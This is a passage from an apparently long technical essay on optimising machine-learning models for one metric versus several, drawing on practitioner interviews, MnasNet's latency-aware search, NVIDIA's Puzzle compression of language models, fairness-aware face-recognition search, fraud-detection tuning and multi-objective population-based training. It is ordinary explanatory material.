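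Ray's tutorial fetches the best result separately for each of its two metrics, a loss to minimise and a gain to maximise. Four of the ten trials it displays are undominated, but the two commands return only those at the ends of the front and omit the two compromises between them. Similarly, the bank's team would have seen A and C but not B if it had asked only for the most accurate model and the most even-handed one.

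### What users put into the number

Documentation shows what is easy to do with a tool, and two interview studies give some idea of what people do in practice. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people between May and July 2022 who had used AutoML at work, in fields from healthcare to music streaming. For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 users between October 2019 and March 2020.

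A healthcare data scientist interviewed by Sun and colleagues recalled using a platform in a project with a non-governmental organisation. As far as the interviewee remembered, the platform reported only precision for classification, not accuracy or F1. This is a serious limitation because a user who sees only precision can't easily discover that a model has poor recall, whatever the search was maximising. If 100 patients have a disease and a model flags ten of them and nobody else, its precision is 100 per cent even though it misses 90 patients. The interviewee was describing what the platform displayed, which may differ from what it optimised. Sun and colleagues count this interviewee among three who checked the results by hand.

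Four others added their own aims to the optimisation objective, using knowledge they had collected from the field they worked in. One, a research manager at a technology company in China, described AutoML as built on "the greatest common divisor among the needs of all users". In supply-chain work, for instance, a company wants to keep a reasonable level of stock, but a data scientist won't know to include this unless somebody in the industry explains it. The manager said that translating such knowledge into an objective was the most valuable part of the work, and that AutoML could not do it.

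These four had worked with machine learning for 11 years on average, compared with about four years for the other 15 interviewees. The sample is small, but the difference fits a broader observation by Sun and colleagues that less expert users rely more on what the platform offers and are less likely to find ways around it. If so, experts may use the single-metric field to enter a formula, while beginners may leave it set to accuracy.

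Xin and colleagues recorded which tasks people did by hand and which they automated. Eleven of the 16 automated hyperparameter tuning. The four who turned business requirements into objectives for the model all did so by hand. They worked on credit scoring, medical claims, travel recommendations and supply-chain risk. So in these cases people chose their aims before the search began, and the tool affected only how they had to express them.

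That decision can itself be difficult. The chief technology officer of a small software company told Xin and colleagues that businesses think about accuracy in ways that are "really really different" from the usual metrics, and that agreeing on a definition meant consulting many people. They would still have needed to consult those people if their tool had accepted several objectives.

### What users do about the rest

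Many of these users consider more than the metric when choosing a model, although the calculation in the previous section assumed that only the metric matters. One participant in the study by Xin and colleagues put models on devices with little memory and chose the input features by hand. Another, at a financial firm, had to have each model vetted for security before release. A third, whose model directly affected the users of a social network, released it in stages under human supervision. Six participants went back to building models by hand for their most critical projects because they had to justify how a model worked.

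Several people interviewed by Sun and colleagues also avoided using AutoML for high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis. Others didn't try to raise the metric very far. The head of technology at a health organisation in Kenya was satisfied with a chatbot that was right about 80 per cent of the time. A team that stops once a model is good enough selects less strongly for the metric, which does less damage to goals that compete with it.

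With these practices, using a tool that optimizes a single number is less likely to mean neglecting everything else. But a check after the search can only reject a model. If the bank's team finds that model A's gap between men and women is too wide, it still needs another search, or a record of the gap for every earlier trial, to find model B.

Checks can also preserve old faults. One interviewee at an insurance company said her team compared a new credit-scoring model with its predecessor and took a large difference as a sign that something might be wrong. This will catch a model that behaves strangely. But if the old model treated women unfairly, a new model that did the same would pass, and one that treated them fairly might look suspicious.

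In the least supervised arrangement that Sun and colleagues describe, a researcher at a social network used AutoML to retrain a model in the background whenever new data arrived, and could release the result automatically if it passed a threshold. Such a process couldn't use a front of several models unless someone supplied a rule for choosing among them. The team needed a single number because it wanted the process to run without people, and it would have needed one whichever tool it used.

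### Other reasons for using one metric

Even if most people tune on one metric, the software may not be the cause. The most detailed evidence is in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), for which Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed 71 about why they tuned models by hand, by grid search (trying every combination of a few values), by random search or by Bayesian optimisation. The researchers didn't ask how many objectives people used, so their results are only indirect evidence on this question.

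More than 97 per cent of the survey participants wanted tuning to improve a model's performance, which Hasebrook and colleagues define in terms of a specified metric. But 77 per cent also wanted to save computation, 76 per cent to save themselves effort, and 69 per cent to understand the model better. About 63 per cent were trying to satisfy requirements from clients, ethics commissions or other stakeholders. Participants had several aims, though some concerned the tuning process rather than the resulting model.

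The survey also allows a rough test of the software's influence, because manual tuning does not require a user to enter a single metric. About 70 per cent of those who used manual tuning did so to improve performance, much the same as for grid search and Bayesian optimisation. About a third did so to satisfy stakeholders' requirements, a share similar to that for Bayesian optimisation. If the software were the main reason people concentrate on performance, fewer of those tuning by hand should have given performance as their reason.

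I would not put much weight on this comparison, 

a sceptic could fairly reply, because about 85 per cent of the participants had used more than one method, and habits learned with software may carry over to tuning by hand. People also chose their methods to suit their aims. One interviewee preferred manual tuning precisely because some requirements, such as smooth behaviour of the model's output, were hard to formalise. In that case the need for a number drove the person away from the software, and the requirement survived.

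Benchmarks and research customs are a plausible alternative explanation. Hasebrook and colleagues observe that most research on tuning maximises predictive accuracy on validation data, and Karl and colleagues complain that introductory textbooks often assume a single clear metric. A person who learns from such books will probably start with accuracy, whatever objectives the tool allows. A product manager also told Xin and colleagues that standard metrics made it easy to compare different types of model, which is harder if every team has its own formula.

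An audience's expectations affect the choice of method. Two academics told Hasebrook and colleagues that they used grid search because Bayesian optimisation was uncommon in their field and they would have had to explain it in their papers. A Pareto front would probably meet the same resistance, though nobody asked them about it. Clients may have a similar effect, since a single percentage is much easier to present than eight models with different strengths. Someone who worked at a start-up told Sun and colleagues that too much technical detail only confuses clients.

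There is less evidence about managers' targets. The interviews show that businesses have their own ideas of accuracy and that data scientists have to negotiate over them, but not that managers demand a single number or reward staff for one. Such targets may well be common, but these studies were not designed to find them.

Habit and unfamiliarity are better supported as explanations. Some of Hasebrook and colleagues' interviewees used whatever method was customary in their research group, and two avoided Bayesian optimisation because they felt they didn't understand it well enough. People who avoid a single-objective method for this reason will presumably also avoid one that requires them to learn about dominance and reference points. Simplicity is also a reasonable argument for using a single objective. Honegumi's teaching page *Single- vs. Multi-Objective Optimization* describes single-objective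 search as easier to interpret and often faster, but cautions that it can oversimplify a problem with competing aims.

Users' habits are hard to separate from their software because habits often form around a tool's defaults. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools* (Majidi, Openja and colleagues, 2022) examined about 22,000 GitHub projects that used AutoML tools. Among projects that used the ten most popular tools, 92.5 per cent used only one of them. Most people evidently do not switch tools as their aims change, so the features of the tool they started with may matter a good deal.

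### What nobody has measured

Majidi and colleagues come closest to recording what people do with the software rather than what they remember in an interview. They collected the projects' code in December 2021 and counted calls to each tool's functions. Optuna received the most, almost 35,000, and on average 40.9 per cent of the usage of the ten tools was for hyperparameter optimisation. Three-quarters of the projects were less than five months old and had fewer than two contributors, so the counts may not reflect how a bank or a hospital uses the tools.

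The study didn't count objectives, but researchers could do so with the same kind of data. Optuna users who want several objectives have to list a direction for each in their code, so the share of projects that do this would show how often people use the option when it is available. If that share were very low, a lack of software could hardly be the main obstacle, at least for Optuna users. The count would miss teams that combine their aims in a formula, since a formula looks like an ordinary single objective in the code.

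Researchers would have to vary the tool to find out whether it changes what developers build. They could give comparable teams the same data and client requirements, and randomly assign each team software that prompts for either one metric or several. They could then compare the metrics each team recorded and the models it chose, including how those models did on properties that the client had mentioned but the software had not prompted for. No published study seems to have done this. The interviews and surveys show that developers have several aims and that some find ways to pursue them with a single score, but they cannot show how many developers would have chosen a different model with a different tool.

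## Architecture search experiments on phone speed and face recognition

Researchers in architecture search have experimented with changing the score their software uses and published the resulting networks. In about 2018, one line of this work added speed on a phone as a second aim alongside accuracy. About four years later, another added equal treatment of men and women in face recognition.

### How speed entered the reward

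Zoph, Le and others found NASNet, an early success of architecture search, by rewarding accuracy alone. It classified 74.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but took 183 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 1 phone. MobileNetV2, which engineers had designed by hand for phones, reached 72.0 per cent in 75 milliseconds.

At Google, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, added latency, the time a network takes to process one image, to the reward. A few groups had already searched for accuracy and size together, but on small image collections. The reward for a network m was

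ACC(m) × (LAT(m)/T)^w,

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is latency and T is a target latency, which they set at 75 milliseconds. The exponent w is negative, so a slower network earns less.

The researchers chose w after observing that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5 per cent in relative terms (from 72 to 75.6 per cent, say). They wanted two networks that differed in this way to earn about the same reward, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, so w = −log 1.05/log 2, or about −0.07. The exponent therefore reflects the trade-off between accuracy and latency in the available networks, and nobody asked phone owners how much accuracy they would give up for speed. The researchers gave networks at different points on the Pareto front similar rewards so that one search would visit many of them and people could choose afterwards.

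The last column of this table applies the formula to four networks, with accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Latency | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet: accuracy-only search | 183 ms | 74.0% | 69.5 |
| Two-aim search, same search space as NASNet | 100 ms | 72.0% | 70.6 |
| MobileNetV2: designed by hand | 75 ms | 72.0% | 72.0 |
| MnasNet: two-aim search, new search space | 78 ms | 75.2% | 75.0 |

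NASNet is two points more accurate than the network in the second row, but at 183 milliseconds it would need an accuracy of 75.1 per cent to earn the same reward. The target T does not affect this comparison, because with the same exponent above and below the target it multiplies every reward by the same constant. The exponent alone determines how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth. Taking logarithms turns the reward into a weighted sum, log accuracy minus 0.07 times log latency. Maximising this sum can miss networks where the Pareto front, plotted on logarithmic scales, curves inward.

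Tan and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, with an exponent of 0 for networks within the target and −1 for slower ones, so that a network taking 150 milliseconds lost half its reward. The search then concentrated on fast networks, whereas with the gentler exponent it explored latencies from below 40 to above 110 milliseconds.

The search sampled about 8,000 networks, training each one for five passes over the ImageNet training images and timing it on a real phone. This took four and a half days on 64 of Google's machine-learning processors. The team timed the networks on a phone because the usual substitute, a count of arithmetic operations, was misleading. NASNet and the first MobileNet need almost the same number of operations, but NASNet took 183 milliseconds and MobileNet 113. The team then trained the 15 best candidates in full and reported three, which ranged from 75.2 per cent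 accuracy at 78 milliseconds to 76.7 per cent at 103.

MnasNet was 2.3 times as fast as NASNet and 1.2 percentage points more accurate, but the team had changed the search space as well as adding speed as a second aim. Earlier searches designed a few small modules and repeated them throughout the network, while the new one let different parts of the network have different structures. When the team used the two-aim reward in the old search space, latency fell by 45 per cent and accuracy fell by two percentage points. The second aim made the network faster but less accurate, and the new search space then improved both speed and accuracy. This comparison is imperfect because the accuracy-only figures are those of the original NASNet, whose designers had searched on smaller images.

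The software still received one number, and Tan and colleagues used the same controller as NASNet's designers. So in this case researchers could pursue a second aim with a tool that required a single score, although somebody had to decide to include latency in the score and connect a phone to measure it. Others soon did the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reviewed several multi-objective strategies for raising accuracy while reducing memory and computation.

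### Architecture search for language models

A search that trains thousands of candidates is hardly possible for large language models. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) lists prohibitive cost among the main obstacles. In *Puzzle* (2024), Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA worked around this by starting from a finished model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and looking for more efficient substitutes for its parts. With 54 options for each of the model's 80 layers, there are about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

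The method has four steps.

1. Train each substitute to imitate the part it would replace.
2. Put each substitute into the original model on its own, and measure how far the model's predictions of the next piece of text move away from the original predictions.
3. Measure each substitute's memory use and running time on the chip that will run the final model.
4. Choose one option per layer so that the sum of the deviations is as small as possible, subject to limits on memory and latency and a minimum throughput (the amount of text processed per second).

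This search used the constraint method described earlier, scoring models on quality and setting limits on efficiency. After further training, the resulting model had up to 2.17 times the throughput of the original. It kept 98.4 per cent of the original's accuracy on average across several benchmarks, but only 93.4 per cent of its score on a summarisation test.

The quality score can be narrow or broad, and Bercovich and colleagues compared the two on a smaller Llama model. They ran one search with the general measure of deviation and another with accuracy on half the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The second search's model did better on the other half of MMLU, with 66.2 per cent against 64.9, but worse on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, with 7.57 against 8.06. The two models had nearly the same throughput, so this is fairly direct evidence that selecting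 on a narrow metric can weaken an ability the metric doesn't measure, though it comes from only one pair of models.

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason. The team searched for the layers in which a model most needs full attention, a computationally demanding operation that compares each piece of text with everything before it. The layers that mattered most for MMLU were not necessarily the ones that mattered for retrieving facts from a text, so a search that scored only one of these tasks could remove full attention from layers where the other needs it. The team therefore used a separate search objective for each type of task. They later chose the dimensions of the attention layers with generation throughput as a direct target, and this search raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.8 to 34.9 per cent while throughput stayed almost the same. The number of parameters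 was a poor guide to speed, as the number of operations had been on phones.

More recent searches include several efficiency aims at once. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, compressed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. They required 1.6 times the throughput on long texts and 1.2 times on short ones, and met both targets. They also noticed that their quality score could miss damage to a model's ability to understand long documents, because predicting the next piece of text depends mostly on what came just before it. For the attention layers, they therefore used accuracy on a test of reasoning over long texts.

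The score on that test still fell from 48.75 to 42.25 per cent at the highest reasoning effort, although the model's average over eight benchmarks rose slightly and its score on another long-text test rose by almost nine points. Including an aim in a search evidently does not guarantee that the finished model will meet it.

Throughput also didn't account for the length of answers. After further training to improve its reasoning, the compressed model wrote 57 per cent more text per answer than the original at medium effort, which offset part of the gain in speed. Bercovich and colleagues now recommend measuring how many requests a system completes rather than how fast it produces text.

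In July 2026, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues used an iterative version of the method to shrink a model from 120.7 billion parameters to 75.3 billion (*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*). Throughput roughly doubled at a fixed speed for each user, and one chip could handle eight requests of a million tokens (short pieces of text) each at once, instead of one. Average accuracy fell from 71.9 to 70.7 per cent. Performance on software engineering fell most, so the team added training aimed at it, which had only a small effect.

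Other groups also search mainly for efficiency. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes one search for low latency and another for the best use of a given number of parameters. *LLMForge* (2026) reports using NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that ranks candidates by dominance, to search for small language models on four types of hardware. In one comparison, NSGA-II reached a hypervolume of 1.05, against 0.97 for random sampling.

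These language-model searches optimise for quality, speed, memory and size, but not for fairness between groups of people or safety properties such as refusing dangerous requests. The six categories of benchmarks reported for the July 2026 model cover knowledge, reasoning, acting as an agent, conversation, long texts and languages, but neither fairness nor safety. This does not mean that compression damages those properties. A score that rewards closeness to the original model's predictions may preserve much of its behaviour, good and bad, at least on the kinds of text used for scoring. But a team that does not test for such damage is unlikely to notice it.

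### Face recognition

Face recognition is a harder test of the worry about neglect, because errors can lead to arrests and may affect some groups more than others. Most attempts to reduce this disparity change the training data, the loss or the finished model's outputs. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) asked whether the choice of architecture and hyperparameters also matters.

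The researchers studied identification, in which software compares a photograph with a gallery of known people. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software looks for the closest match. The error is the share of photographs whose closest match shows somebody else. To measure fairness, the researchers ranked each photograph by how many photographs of other people lie closer to it than the nearest other photograph of the same person. The rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average ranks for men and women, classified by perceived gender.

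In the first experiment, the team trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced parts of two celebrity photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They trained each architecture 9 to 13 times with different losses, optimisers (the rules that adjust the weights) and learning rates, for a total of 355 runs. Among models with an error below 0.3, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2.

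Both correlations are positive but weak, so more accurate models tended to be only slightly fairer. As calculated earlier, with a correlation of 0.113, choosing the most accurate of 100 candidates would do little for fairness. The most accurate models also had low disparities on VGGFace2, but not on CelebA. Dooley and colleagues conclude that choosing an architecture for accuracy alone is "a losing strategy for fairness", which fits the CelebA results better than the VGGFace2 results.

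The Dual Path Network (DPN) had the lowest error on both datasets and was on both Pareto fronts. The most accurate model is always on the front unless there is a tie, so this doesn't show that accuracy and fairness are compatible. The positive correlations are better evidence against a simple conflict. The definition of the metric is too, because a network that made no errors would have a rank of zero for every photograph and therefore no disparity.

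For the second experiment, the team built a search space around DPN. Each network repeated a block of three operations, with nine choices for each operation, giving 729 possible architectures. The search chose the architecture, loss, optimiser and learning rate together. It used the open-source tuner SMAC3 with ParEGO, a method that keeps changing the weights on the scores. SMAC3 also let the team stop training poor candidates after as few as 25 of the 100 passes through the data.

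The team ran one search on each dataset and selected three networks from CelebA and one from VGGFace2. It then trained these and the best existing networks three times each, and applied three standard methods of reducing bias. "Flipped" randomly changes some training labels for the group that the network recognises better. "Angular" varies the required separation between faces by group. SensitiveNets is meant to remove information about gender and similar attributes from the network's output. Each cell below gives the error in per cent, then the rank disparity, and lower is better for both.

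| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 (found by search) | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra method | 3.66; 0.23 | 3.56; 0.27 | 4.09; 0.27 | 5.47; 0.38 |
| Flipped | 4.95; 0.18 | 5.87; 0.32 | 5.73; 0.45 | 5.75; 0.44 |
| Angular | 4.14; 0.25 | 6.06; 0.36 | 5.47; 0.26 | 5.23; 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20; 0.41 | 4.76; 0.34 | 4.75; 0.25 | 5.03; 0.30 |

| CelebA | SMAC_000 (found by search) | SMAC_010 (found by search) | SMAC_680 (found by search) | ArcFace |
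|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra method | 3.25; 2.18 | 4.14; 2.27 | 3.22; 1.96 | 11.30; 4.6 |
| Flipped | 5.20; 0.03 | 12.27; 5.46 | 12.42; 4.50 | 13.56; 2.70 |
| Angular | 3.45; 2.28 | 4.50; 2.50 | 3.80; 4.16 | 9.90; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.45; 2.18 | 3.99; 2.12 | 3.29; 2.09 | 9.10; 3.00 |

On VGGFace2, the network from the search dominates all nine combinations of an existing network and a bias-reduction method. On CelebA, SMAC_680 dominates every version of ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method. Dooley and colleagues also report a much lower error for ArcFace on CelebA, 4.35 per cent, but SMAC_680 beats that too. The standard bias-reduction methods were unreliable, and all three made DPN worse on both measures.

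The advantage over a good existing network is smaller. The abstract says the new models dominate all other high-performance architectures, but plain DPN has a lower error on VGGFace2 than SMAC_301 (3.56 per cent against 3.66), so neither dominates the other. The most striking result, a disparity of 0.03, came from flipping labels for SMAC_000. Label flipping more than doubled the disparity of the other two networks found on CelebA and raised their errors above 12 per cent, so it would be risky to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

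The networks found by the search were more accurate than the existing networks on six other face datasets. They were also fairer on two datasets with labels for race and age, although the search had used only gender. Dooley and colleagues also trained a small classifier to guess gender from the final layer of each network. It was right 70 per cent of the time for the new network, SMAC_301, and 86 to 91 per cent for three versions of DPN. This suggests that SMAC_301 separates faces by gender less clearly, which may be part of why it is fairer.

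The main comparisons don't include a search for accuracy alone in the same space, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the second aim and how much from the new architectures and hyperparameter tuning. The MnasNet experiments had shown how much a change of search space can contribute. Adding fairness as an aim was not enough on its own. When the team used NSGA-II instead of SMAC3, the resulting network had an error of about 13 per cent and a disparity of 0.60, both much worse than plain DPN's.

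Dooley and colleagues studied only a few datasets and caution that their results may not hold for other data or other fairness measures. They want much more testing across demographic groups before anyone uses such networks in practice. They also warn that lower measured bias does not settle whether people should use face recognition at all.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. Dooley and colleagues describe their study as the first to use architecture search for fairness, but *The Larger The Fairer?* (2022), published some months earlier, described a search for accurate and fair networks that also met a latency limit. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a search on images of skin lesions that chooses both the architecture and the mix of groups in each batch of training data. These two papers make it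 more plausible that architecture affects fairness, but they don't test the face-recognition results.

### Why speed came first

As recently as 2025, *MoENAS* criticised architecture searches for small devices for focusing on accuracy and efficiency and overlooking fairness and robustness.

One explanation is that speed is easier to measure than fairness. Timing a network requires no information about the people in the data and gives a result in a familiar unit, milliseconds. Measuring fairness requires group labels, enough examples of each group, and a choice among formal definitions, of which Dooley and colleagues count dozens. Running times also add up across layers, so the method in *Puzzle* can check a latency limit without building the whole model. There is no obvious way to calculate a performance gap between men and women by adding up values for each layer.

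But ease of measurement can't be the whole explanation. Once a collection of faces has gender labels, the software can calculate rank disparity from the same comparisons that give the error, with almost no extra computation. When the NVIDIA team thought that its usual score missed damage to long-text reasoning, it ran a long-text benchmark for each attention layer it considered replacing. It could have scored the same replacements on a fairness benchmark.

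Commercial value fits these cases better as an explanation. Bercovich and colleagues point out in *Puzzle* that throughput is inversely proportional to cost, so a company saves money when the model it runs becomes faster. A model that needs too much memory may not run on a customer's hardware. But when a face-recognition system misidentifies someone, that person bears most of the harm and usually has no say in which network the developer picks. This explanation is an inference from what researchers chose to measure, since the papers don't record how their teams weighed the alternatives.

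Beliefs about the causes of bias probably mattered as well. Engineers know that a network's structure affects its speed, but according to Dooley and colleagues, the conventional view was that bias comes from the training data. People who held that view had little reason to look for fairer architectures.

*The Larger The Fairer?* found that, within the same series of networks, larger ones generally had more similar accuracy across groups. A search that rewards speed tends to favour smaller networks. If the paper's finding holds more widely, adding speed as an aim without also adding fairness could produce less fair models than searching for accuracy alone.

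## Tuning experiments that compare one aim with several

The architecture-search experiments never cleanly compared one aim with two. This comparison is easier in hyperparameter tuning, because researchers can keep the data, candidate settings and budget the same and change only the score.

### Fraud detection at a bank

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared tuning for one aim with tuning for several on more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, somebody applies under a stolen or invented identity and runs up the account's credit line.

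The ordinary search maximised recall, here the share of fraud caught. The model was allowed to wrongly refuse at most 5 per cent of honest applicants, a limit the business set to avoid losing customers. So even the "single-objective" search handled a second aim, through the constraint method. The fairness-aware search added a third aim, equal treatment of age groups, measured as the lowest rate of wrongful refusal in any age group divided by the highest. A value of 100 per cent means all groups face the same risk, and 50 per cent means one group faces twice the risk of another.

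The fairness-aware score was a weighted sum of recall and this ratio, usually with equal weights. The team tried it with random search, with TPE (a form of Bayesian optimisation) and with Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates. Every search had the same training budget, enough to train 24 models on the full training data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of fraud caught, then the fairness ratio as a percentage, both measured on test data and averaged over 15 runs.

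| Search method | Recall only | Equal weights | Automatic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1; 45.0 | 62.6; 68.6 | not tried |
| TPE | 68.5; 33.7 | 59.2; 80.0 | not tried |
| Hyperband | 68.4; 35.2 | 52.6; 81.3 | 64.0; 74.2 |

In the headline result, which compares the two ends of the Hyperband row, fairness rose by 111 per cent and recall fell by 6 per cent. The fairer model catches 640 of every 1,000 frauds instead of 684, but the worst-treated age group's risk of wrongful refusal falls from about 2.8 times that of the best-treated group to about 1.3 times. Cruz and colleagues calculate that the bank would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants.

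The other combinations lost more recall. With equal weights, Hyperband lost 23 per cent and TPE lost 14 per cent. The automatic version resets the weight on recall at each round to 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average recall). If the current candidates average 40 per cent on fairness and 60 per cent on recall, recall gets a weight of 0.4 and fairness 0.6. This version did better even when the two measures were weighted equally, averaging 69.1 against 67.0. One likely reason is that models catch little fraud in the early rounds, when they have seen little data. The rule then puts more weight on recall, so Hyperband is less likely to drop candidates that would have become good at catching fraud.

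Much of the gain required no change to the search itself. Random search draws the same settings regardless of the scores, so fairness could affect only which finished model the team kept. That choice alone raised the fairness ratio from 45.0 to 68.6 per cent. An earlier version of the work, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), reports the same test under another name. It used an ordinary random search, followed by a final choice that weighed both measures. The ratio rose from 40.4 to 66.6 per cent, while recall fell from 67.4 to 63.8 per cent. A team whose tool accepts only one metric could do the same by recording each trial's wrongful refusals by age group and choosing a model afterwards.

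The fairness-aware searches required no extra training. As in face recognition, measuring fairness takes almost no extra computation once the group labels exist. Here, those labels are the ages of the people in the validation data.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. In the 2020 version, Cruz and colleagues reported a 70.6 per cent gain in fairness for a 9.3 per cent loss of recall on the same fraud data. The fairness-aware search reached nearly the same ratio in both versions, 74.9 per cent in the first and 74.2 in the second, while ordinary Hyperband's ratio fell from 43.9 to 35.2 per cent. Ordinary Hyperband did not optimise for fairness, so nothing held its ratio steady between the two sets of runs.

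Tuning can also fail to find a fair model. Wu and Wang (2021), in *FairAutoML*, searched for four hours on a dataset about bank customers, using only XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They found no model whose rates of positive predictions differed by less than 0.01 between groups. Adding a method that enforces fairness during training solved this, but some trials then needed 10 to 100 times as much computation.

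On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, however, a search for accuracy alone did as well as the fairness-aware system at finding accurate models within the fairness limit when the tool could choose among several types of model. Wu and Wang also found that the fairness-constrained method of Perrone and colleagues did worse than an accuracy-only tool at finding such models. They put this down partly to its search method, which ignored how long different models take to train.

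### Equal scores, unequal models

In the fraud experiment, adding fairness as a second aim reduced predictive performance only slightly, because models that were about equally good at catching fraud differed widely in fairness. Cruz and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations on each of three datasets and found this wide spread at every level of predictive performance.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the general problem, which they called underspecification. The data and the metric do not determine which of many equally good models training will produce. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a workshop paper on medical imaging, notes that models with similar validation accuracy can therefore differ substantially on data unlike their training data. This can happen even when the models differ only in their random seed, the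 number that fixes the chance elements of training. The paper adds this variation to the usual statistical comparison of two methods and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to call one method better.

In the earlier calculation, underspecification corresponds to a large spread in the part of the unmeasured property that the metric does not predict. If the team records the property, it can use this spread to choose a model that scores better on the property and almost as well on the metric.

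The spread in fairness alone would mean only that a search for accuracy neglects fairness, but there is some evidence that it also reduces it. On Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, the 2020 paper plots thousands of models and finds that fairness tends to fall as accuracy rises. One model was 44.8 per cent fairer than the most accurate one and only 0.8 per cent less accurate. As ordinary searches used more of their budget, accuracy rose and fairness typically fell. A longer search could therefore reduce fairness on these datasets, whereas the positive correlations in the face-recognition experiment suggested that it would improve fairness slightly.

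### Population-based training with several aims

Population-based training replaces its worse models with copies of its better ones, so it has to rank them. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) ranks them in two stages instead of by a single score.

1. Sort by dominance. The software sorts the models into successive fronts, undominated models first, just as the BlackRock tool sorts past trials into levels. Every model in an earlier front ranks above every model in a later one.
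2. Break ties by spacing. Within the first front, the model with the best score on the first aim ranks first. The next place goes to the model farthest from those already ranked, measured by the distance between their scores, and this repeats until the front is used up. The later fronts follow in the same way.

Of the four invented loan models, A, B and C form the first front and D forms the second. A ranks first because it is the most accurate. C is farther from A than B is, so C ranks second, B third and D last. The bottom quarter of the population then copies models from the top quarter, so D would become a copy of A with slightly altered hyperparameters. The spacing rule favours models unlike those already ranked, which keeps the population from crowding into one part of the front. The rule also depends on units, because rescaling can change which model is farthest away.

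The main experiments covered three kinds of task. They used a population of 32 networks, trained for 100 passes through the data, with a round of copying every two passes.

- Precision and recall, on three datasets: Adult, Higgs (particle collisions) and a set of clicks on adverts.
- Accuracy and fairness between men and women, on Adult and on the CelebA photographs. Some runs used two measures of fairness, for three aims in all.
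- Accuracy and adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. This used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

Dushatskiy and colleagues ran each method ten times on the tabular data and five times on the images. They compared the new method, MO-PBT, with random search, with PBT on each aim alone, and with two versions of PBT that combine the scores into one. One version drew new random weights at each evaluation, and the other gave each model its best score under any of 100 random sets of weights. They also compared MO-PBT with MO-ASHA, a multi-objective method that stops weak trials early, both with and without Bayesian optimisation.

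MO-PBT had the highest average hypervolume on every task. The table gives the validation results for Higgs. Coverage measures how widely a front is spread. Lines drawn from a reference point divide the space of scores into 361 sectors, and coverage is the percentage of sectors that contain a model from the front.

| Method | Hypervolume (× 100) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MO-PBT | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| PBT on precision alone | 38.1 | 22.0 |
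| MO-ASHA | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| PBT, best of 100 weightings | 37.4 | 17.8 |
| Random search | 36.9 | 27.9 |
| PBT, new random weights each time | 36.5 | 22.3 |
| MO-ASHA with Bayesian optimisation | 36.3 | 19.2 |
| PBT on recall alone | 33.4 | 14.4 |

The coverage column is the most relevant to the worry about a single objective. Every version of PBT that ranked models by one number covered less of the front than random search did. In plots of all the models from each run, those from the single-score versions are concentrated in one area, while MO-PBT's are spread along the whole trade-off. This is probably because PBT copies models and random search doesn't. Each round of PBT replaces the worst quarter of the population with near-copies of the best, so if one number defines "best", the population soon consists of descendants of a few top models.

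Random weights did not prevent the clustering here, even though a search with changing random weights can in theory find the whole front. The theory assumes that the search keeps the solutions it found under earlier weights. In PBT, a model that does badly under one draw of weights may be overwritten before a draw that would have favoured it.

Dushatskiy and colleagues say that scalarised PBT, which combines the aims into one score, generally did better than PBT on a single aim. On Higgs, however, PBT on precision alone had a higher hypervolume than either scalarised version.

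When PBT selected for fairness alone, it produced mostly inaccurate models. Many classifiers in the CelebA populations gave everyone the same answer, which treats men and women identically. On Adult, selecting for fairness alone gave a hypervolume of 2.80, compared with 3.64 for random search and 3.81 for MO-PBT. Selecting for accuracy alone was just as one-sided in the robustness task, where it reached a hypervolume of 24.5 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 35.0 for MO-PBT. A developer who tuned only for a worthy aim such as fairness would therefore also neglect other aims.

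However, these tasks make a search for accuracy alone likely to neglect the other aim, because each lets the search adjust a weight in the training loss that trades one aim directly against the other. In the robustness task, for example, the search could reduce the weight on resisting altered images to zero. Many ordinary searches adjust only settings such as tree depth and learning rate, which affect fairness or robustness less directly, so they may do less harm.

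Hypervolume improved as the population grew from 16 to 32 to 64. The gains were greater with three aims than with two, since covering a front in three dimensions takes more models. MO-ASHA improved at a similar rate when given correspondingly more time.

### What hypervolume rewards

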